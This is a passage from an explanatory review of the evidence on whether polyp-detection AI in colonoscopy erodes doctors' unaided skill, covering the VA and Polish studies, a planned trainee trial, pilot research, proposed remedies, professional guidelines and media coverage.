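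This is the opposite of the mechanism proposed in the deskilling study, in which people who expect help search less. Both could be true, since a beginner is forming habits that an experienced doctor already has. But a comparison of three doctors with three others can't show much. The interval of 2.9 to 7.6 doesn't account for differences between the doctors, and Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%. If doctors' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two groups of three has a standard error of about 4 points, before counting any variation among patients. Including both sources of variation widens the interval to roughly −3 to 14. The study also didn't measure the six doctors' skill before or during training, and they had several different mentors.

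### Whether trials overstated the software's benefit

In trials, the software's benefit averages about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that this figure is too high because exposure to AI had already weakened the doctors' unaided work.

Some results from everyday practice fit this idea. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of non-randomised studies by Patel and colleagues, which found no significant benefit from the software. They also cite a study by Levy and colleagues, which found that detection was lower after a busy centre introduced AI than before. In a before-and-after comparison, the baseline comes from doctors who have not yet used the software, so deskilling cannot make the software look better than it is. But the benefit could also shrink outside trials for more ordinary reasons, such as doctors leaving the software off. At an American centre where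 the software was optional, Nehme and colleagues found that doctors turned it on in only 52% of colonoscopies.

A better test needs a control group of doctors who don't have the software at all. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026) included one at the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the US military. Between October 2022 and February 2023, 42 randomly selected VA facilities received GI Genius, and 97 others served as controls. The researchers gave each control facility a random date in place of the software's arrival, so that they could compare the periods before and after at both kinds of site. The data cover more than 334,000 colonoscopies by 816 doctors.

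At the sites with AI, ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, while at the control sites it fell from 51.8% to 51.1%. That is a benefit of 4.9 percentage points relative to the control sites.

Deskilling among the control doctors can explain little of the benefit. The VA did not give them the software. Some may have used a similar system in another job, but even if that caused the entire 0.7-point decline at their sites, it would explain only a seventh of the benefit. The other six sevenths came from detection rising at the equipped sites after the software arrived.

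So the software can raise detection even when the control group has not been deskilled. A milder version of the hypothesis could still be correct, because the gain of 4.9 points is smaller than the 8 points typical of trials. But the gap may have nothing to do with deskilling. The VA study measured the effect of having the software available, whether or not the doctor turned it on. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, about three quarters of the 124 doctors who answered a survey said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies. The VA's patients and doctors also differ from those in most trials. Its patients are mostly male, and its ADR was high from the start.

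The study cannot show whether the doctors at the equipped sites became worse without AI, because the researchers had no record of which colonoscopies used it. The average could hide a loss as large as the Polish one. If the doctors left the software off in a fifth of their colonoscopies, and their unaided ADR had fallen by a fifth, from 50.7% to about 40.6%, an ADR of 58.5% in the remaining colonoscopies would produce the overall 54.9%. That is about 8 points above their old rate, a gain no larger than trials usually report. Dominitz and colleagues therefore describe deskilling as undetermined. A quarter of the surveyed doctors worried about relying on the software too much.

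Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that the VA had used the results in deciding to buy the software for all its facilities, which do about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. The purchase will leave no unexposed control group. It could also allow a much larger version of the Polish comparison, with years of earlier data from the control sites, but only if the VA starts recording whether the software is on during each colonoscopy.

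### A crossover trial in trainees

A randomised trial under way in Greece should measure the effect of AI on trainees more directly. The General University Hospital of Larissa began recruiting in February 2026, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry (NCT07420309) on the website Syfrah (2026). It plans to enrol ten trainees who have had no structured experience with polyp-detection AI. The hospital will randomly assign each trainee to start with AI or conventional training, then switch them to the other. It expects the main results in March 2027.

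The main outcome is the adenoma miss rate, which compares the adenomas a trainee finds with those the supervising expert finds. (The entry defines it as the trainee's number divided by the expert's, but that is the share found, so the miss rate would be one minus that.) If both examine the same patients, this avoids the biggest weakness of the Polish study, because a run of patients with few adenomas would lower a trainee's ADR but would not by itself raise the share of adenomas the trainee misses.

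If training with AI leaves lasting habits, good or bad, trainees who start with it will carry those habits into their months without it. The clearest comparison may therefore be the one before the switch, with only about five trainees in each group. Because the trial enrols only beginners, it will not show whether a doctor with decades of experience can lose a skill.

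## Whether losing unaided skill matters, and what hospitals can do

Even if using polyp-detection AI weakens doctors' own detection, it is unclear how much that matters. In a hospital where the software is always on, the loss might never affect a patient. Some doctors and researchers want their colleagues to keep their full unaided skill anyway, while others would let part of it go. There is also an argument for accepting dependence on the software.

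### The case for keeping unaided skill

In a commentary accompanying the Polish study, Omer Ahmad of University College London warned against "the quiet erosion of fundamental skills", The Hospitalist reported. He suggested that the fall in detection could reflect weaker visual search habits and pattern recognition, and less confidence in diagnosis, according to MedPage Today (2025).

Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, told the Science Media Centre that if doctors lose their unaided skill, a cyber-attack or IT failure that suddenly takes the software away could leave patients worse off than before AI arrived. This danger is probably smaller in colonoscopy than in emergency medicine, because a hospital can usually postpone a colonoscopy until the software works again.

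Levartovsky and Kopylov, gastroenterologists at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, worry more about what doctors miss while the software is working. In a letter about the Polish study, they argued that the software helps less with serrated lesions, the flatter growths that the study left out, than with adenomas. They added that current systems don't warn a doctor who withdraws too fast or leaves part of the lining unseen. A doctor who looks for the software's outlines instead of polyps could miss growths in either case.

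They were most concerned about trainees, who might never develop the search habits of a good endoscopist. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper from September 2026, calls this "never-skilling", to distinguish it from losing a skill. The little evidence on trainees suggests the opposite, since the three Polish doctors who had trained with AI went on to find more serrated lesions than the three who had not. But Budzyń and colleagues agreed in their reply that any deskilling could be greater for serrated lesions, which take more mental effort to detect.

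### Skill reallocation

Van de Sande and colleagues think doctors can reasonably practise a task less once a tool does it reliably. They call this skill reallocation because the doctors can turn their attention to something else. An endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps might take more care to bring the whole lining of the colon into view, or to judge which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

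They also wrote that the Polish study shows skill reallocation already happening, which goes beyond its data. The study measured how often doctors found adenomas, not where they directed their attention. If the doctors had used the freed attention to expose more of the lining, detection should have improved, at least with the software on. But it was lower than in the autumn whether the software was on or off.

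Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Lei et al*, take a similar view of the trade-off. They wrote that calculators may erode people's arithmetic but save time for higher-level work, and that most people consider this progress. They would safeguard "life-critical" skills, such as resuscitation, but don't say whether finding polyps is one of them. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study, and Uri Kopylov co-wrote the letter about trainees, so researchers can be concerned about deskilling and still accept some skill loss.

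### The case for accepting dependence

In comments to the Science Media Centre, Allan Tucker described an argument for accepting the loss of skill, without endorsing it: "who cares if more cancer is identified". He also gave the counterargument that a biased, unsupervised AI could make its own mistakes on a massive scale.

*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports a historical comparison from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at The MetroHealth System in Ohio. Chehade once worried that surgeons who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, the technology had improved so much that they could handle many of those complications without opening it.

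That comparison supports relying on a tool that can handle its own failures. Polyp-detection AI had not reached that point in March 2025, according to Shahnaz Sultan, who led an American guideline panel on it. In a press release that Patient Care Online (2025) quoted, she said it was finding "easy-to-detect lesions" and called it "version 1.0". Surgeons also tend to learn of a complication quickly, whereas an adenoma that both the doctor and the software miss may go undetected for years.

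Patients may not accept full dependence on AI either. In *Endoscopist and Patients' Values and Preferences on Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopy*, Ahmad, de Groof and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,237 people on six continents in 2023, most of whom had never had an endoscopy, and 92% said the physician should remain responsible for decisions. A doctor who cannot judge the lining without the software would find it hard to take that responsibility.

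### When the losses would outweigh the gains

How much these views differ in practice depends partly on how often doctors work without the software and how much it helps when it is on. Suppose it raises ADR by g percentage points above the doctors' old rate when on, and exposure to it lowers ADR by l points when it is off. If u is the share of colonoscopies that doctors do unaided, the overall change in ADR is

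g(1 − u) − l·u

Total detection falls when u, the share of colonoscopies done unaided, is greater than g/(g + l), where g is the gain in detection with AI and l is the loss in unaided detection. If the gain is 8 points, as in trials, and the loss is 6, as in Poland, total detection falls only if doctors do more than 57% of colonoscopies unaided. If the gain is 4 points and the loss is still 6, the threshold is 40%.

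Outages alone would fall far short of either figure. If they affected 1% of colonoscopies, a hospital's overall ADR would fall by 0.06 points. Doctors' decisions not to use the software have a much larger effect. At the American centre where doctors turned it on in only 52% of colonoscopies, 48% were unaided. On these assumptions, overall detection there would rise by 1.3 points if the software adds 8 points, but fall by 0.8 if it adds 4.

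The example assumes that AI exposure caused the whole drop in detection in the Polish study and that patients are alike on days with and without the software. It assumes that the loss is the same however often doctors use the software, although someone who rarely uses it would presumably lose less. It also counts a tiny adenoma the same as a dangerous one.

The gain of 8 points may also be an overestimate. If the doctors in the trials had already lost 6 points to deskilling, as the strongest form of the Polish researchers' suspicion implies, the gain over their old rate would be only 2 points and the threshold would be 25%.

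In the raw figures that Budzyń and colleagues reported, detection with the software on was about 3 percentage points below the unaided rate before AI was introduced. Unaided detection also fell, so on these figures no mix of aided and unaided days would match the old rate. A change in the patients could account for both declines.

Results with the software on also depend on the doctor's own skill. The doctors in trials were still searching for themselves, so they could find polyps that the software missed and dismiss its false alarms. Doctors who had come to rely on the software might do neither, which would shrink the gain in detection. Accepting dependence therefore requires evidence that the software raises detection at first and that detection stays high after years of use.

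### How skills fade

The theory behind these worries is that people lose skills they don't practise, and lose mental skills faster than physical ones. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues applied it to AI in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (2024). They argue that an AI assistant takes over mental work such as recognising patterns, so an expert can keep doing a job while practising its hardest parts less. Because the results remain good, the expert may not notice the decline. Their paper is theoretical, and at the time they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect users' skill. They accept that the loss would matter little if AI became nearly perfect in nearly all circumstances, but doubt that this will happen soon in medicine.

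Much of the evidence comes from pilots. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand and measured how far they strayed from the correct path. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did, which suggests that decades of experience might not protect a doctor from losing unaided skill.

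The Polish researchers cited this research on airline pilots in their reply to letters. But long-haul pilots also make only a few flights a month, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of automation from that of flying less often. The research also measured fine motor control, which has little to do with spotting a polyp on a screen.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), a smaller experiment, also tested mental skills. It put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Their performance on these mental tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying,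 so staying attentive may help preserve the skill.

None of the 16 pilots had been practising the older navigation method that the experiment tested. But the Polish doctors still did 47% of their later colonoscopies in the study without the software, so lack of practice is a weak explanation for the fall in detection.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), Mori said there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The most popular proposal is regular work with the software off. Ahmad recommends it, as do Levartovsky and Kopylov for trainees. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for doctors in general, either in routine work or in simulation. According to Macnamara and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly advised pilots to fly by hand regularly, after a rise in near misses and other signs that manual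 skills were declining.

Nobody has tested whether scheduled sessions without AI preserve doctors' polyp detection, and the Polish study is not encouraging. Its doctors worked without the software on many days, probably far more often than a practice schedule would require, and their unaided detection still fell. Either AI exposure did not cause the fall, or ordinary days without the software are not enough to prevent it. Doctors at the Japanese centre also worked without AI in half of the rooms and showed no decline, but nobody compared them with doctors who always used it.

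The sessions could also harm patients. If the software adds 8 percentage points to ADR, switching it off in a tenth of colonoscopies lowers the overall rate by 0.8 points. Simulation would avoid that harm, but it may not be enough. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that simulator training alone is insufficient for pilots, and that they avoid flying by hand on real flights because they fear triggering monitoring alerts. Doctors might similarly avoid AI-off sessions if hospitals used the results to judge them.

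Separate audits of detection with and without AI would at least show whether there is a problem. An audit would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, and another 820 after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. A large hospital could manage that, but few individual doctors could do so quickly. The hospital would also have to record whether the software was on, which the American veterans' hospitals did not do, and check that patients were similar in both periods.

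Drawing on behavioural research, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that psychological nudging or cognitive forcing might help. Cognitive forcing means making people commit to a judgement before they see the software's. This is harder to arrange in colonoscopy than with a still image, because the software's outlines appear while the doctor is searching. Doctors could inspect each stretch of bowel first without the software and then with it, but this would take longer. A first look may not be enough by itself, because people in the breast-screening experiment searched less thoroughly on their first look when they knew prompts were coming.

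Ahmad also wants professional societies to issue guidelines on monitoring performance and to teach doctors about deskilling, according to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*. But he told MedPage Today that he saw no quick way to work out the problem, and called for studies that track doctors' behaviour as well as their results.

### What professional societies advise

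The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy mainly recommends training and monitoring. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues set out its advice in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, published online in December 2025. The society says doctors should be competent in ordinary endoscopy before they use AI, and should understand how it works and where it fails. They should also know about automation bias and the opposite tendency to distrust a system after seeing it make a mistake, and they should not rely exclusively on AI. Hospitals should monitor measures such as ADR before, during and after introducing AI.

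The society's experts voted on the curriculum's six statements, and between 90% and 99% agreed with each one. This reflects consensus more than evidence, because there were too few prospective studies for formal grading. Mori and colleagues found no study, in endoscopy or elsewhere, that had tested training people to interact better with AI. They also had too little evidence to say whether trainees should start with AI or first learn without it.

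The vote took place in February 2025, six months before the Polish study came out. None of the six statements calls for regular sessions without AI. But the accompanying text cites the Polish study and says hospitals may consider withdrawing the software if it has unwanted effects. It also suggests that a period without AI might be necessary to see how the software has affected doctors' abilities.

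In March 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation for or against using the software. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* explains that the panel accepted the improvement in adenoma detection rate (ADR) as important but had very low certainty about the outcomes it considered critical, which were new cases of colorectal cancer, deaths from it and cancers that appear after a colonoscopy. The association also cited a "close tradeoff" between desirable and undesirable effects, according to Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance* (2025).

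The panel's draft had favoured the software but changed after heavy public comment, as Siddique, who co-wrote the guideline, recalled in UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*. The BMJ, a medical journal that had collaborated on the evidence review, issued its own recommendation against the software shortly afterwards (The Hospitalist, 2025). Both decisions came before the Polish results. Siddique has since named deskilling among the harms to weigh against the benefits, and is particularly concerned about the best-performing doctors. The AGA plans to update its guideline as evidence on cancer and deaths arrives.

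### From one study to a general warning

News reports of the Polish study varied in how cautiously they linked AI to a loss of skill. Fortune (2025) wrote that AI "might be making some doctors worse" and connected the result to over-reliance on automation in aviation. Digital Health used a cautious headline, *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, but wrote in its first sentence that routine use of AI had "reduced" doctors' abilities.

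Some coverage in 2026 was less cautious. In June, Nature published Lenharo's survey of the evidence, which described the study as showing "how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities". Scientific American reprinted it with a subtitle stating that reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers". ThePrint wrote that growing reliance on AI "is eroding" clinicians' ability to do their work themselves. The Nature article included Mori's view that more studies were needed to confirm the effect, but it did not mention the Japanese study that had found no decline.

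The other evidence in the article concerns different problems. In a trial by the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. This result is evidence that AI can hinder learning, but the trial did not test whether people lost a skill they already had. A 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team found that accountants whose automated system was taken away had forgotten how to do routine tasks, but they had used the system for more than a decade, and it was not AI. The Polish study was therefore Lenharo's only evidence that AI weakens the existing skills of experienced professionals.

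The article also cited a poll in which 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling. The figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), which found the same concern among 68% of patients. Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients in the United States in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer. The 77% figure has a margin of error of about 6 points because the sample of doctors was small. The poll covered AI in healthcare generally, including tools that summarise research and draft notes, so it provides little evidence about polyp detection.

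Other surveys give very different figures, partly because their questions differ. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, 88% of doctors were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, and 70% were very or somewhat concerned about trainees, according to EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern*. In a survey that Diagnostic Imaging covered, only 39% of respondents were concerned about over-reliance and a loss of clinical skills. When Ahmad and colleagues asked 476 endoscopists in early 2023 whether AI would lead to dependence or deskilling, 37% agreed (34.8% according to the paper's abstract) and 26% disagreed. None of these surveys measured skill, and doctors' opinions are a poor substitute if Macnamara and colleagues are right that experts may not notice their own decline.

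In October 2026, Diaz reported in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals were nonetheless introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. At the event Tanner covered, Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, said that part of his job was working out which skills clinicians need to keep.
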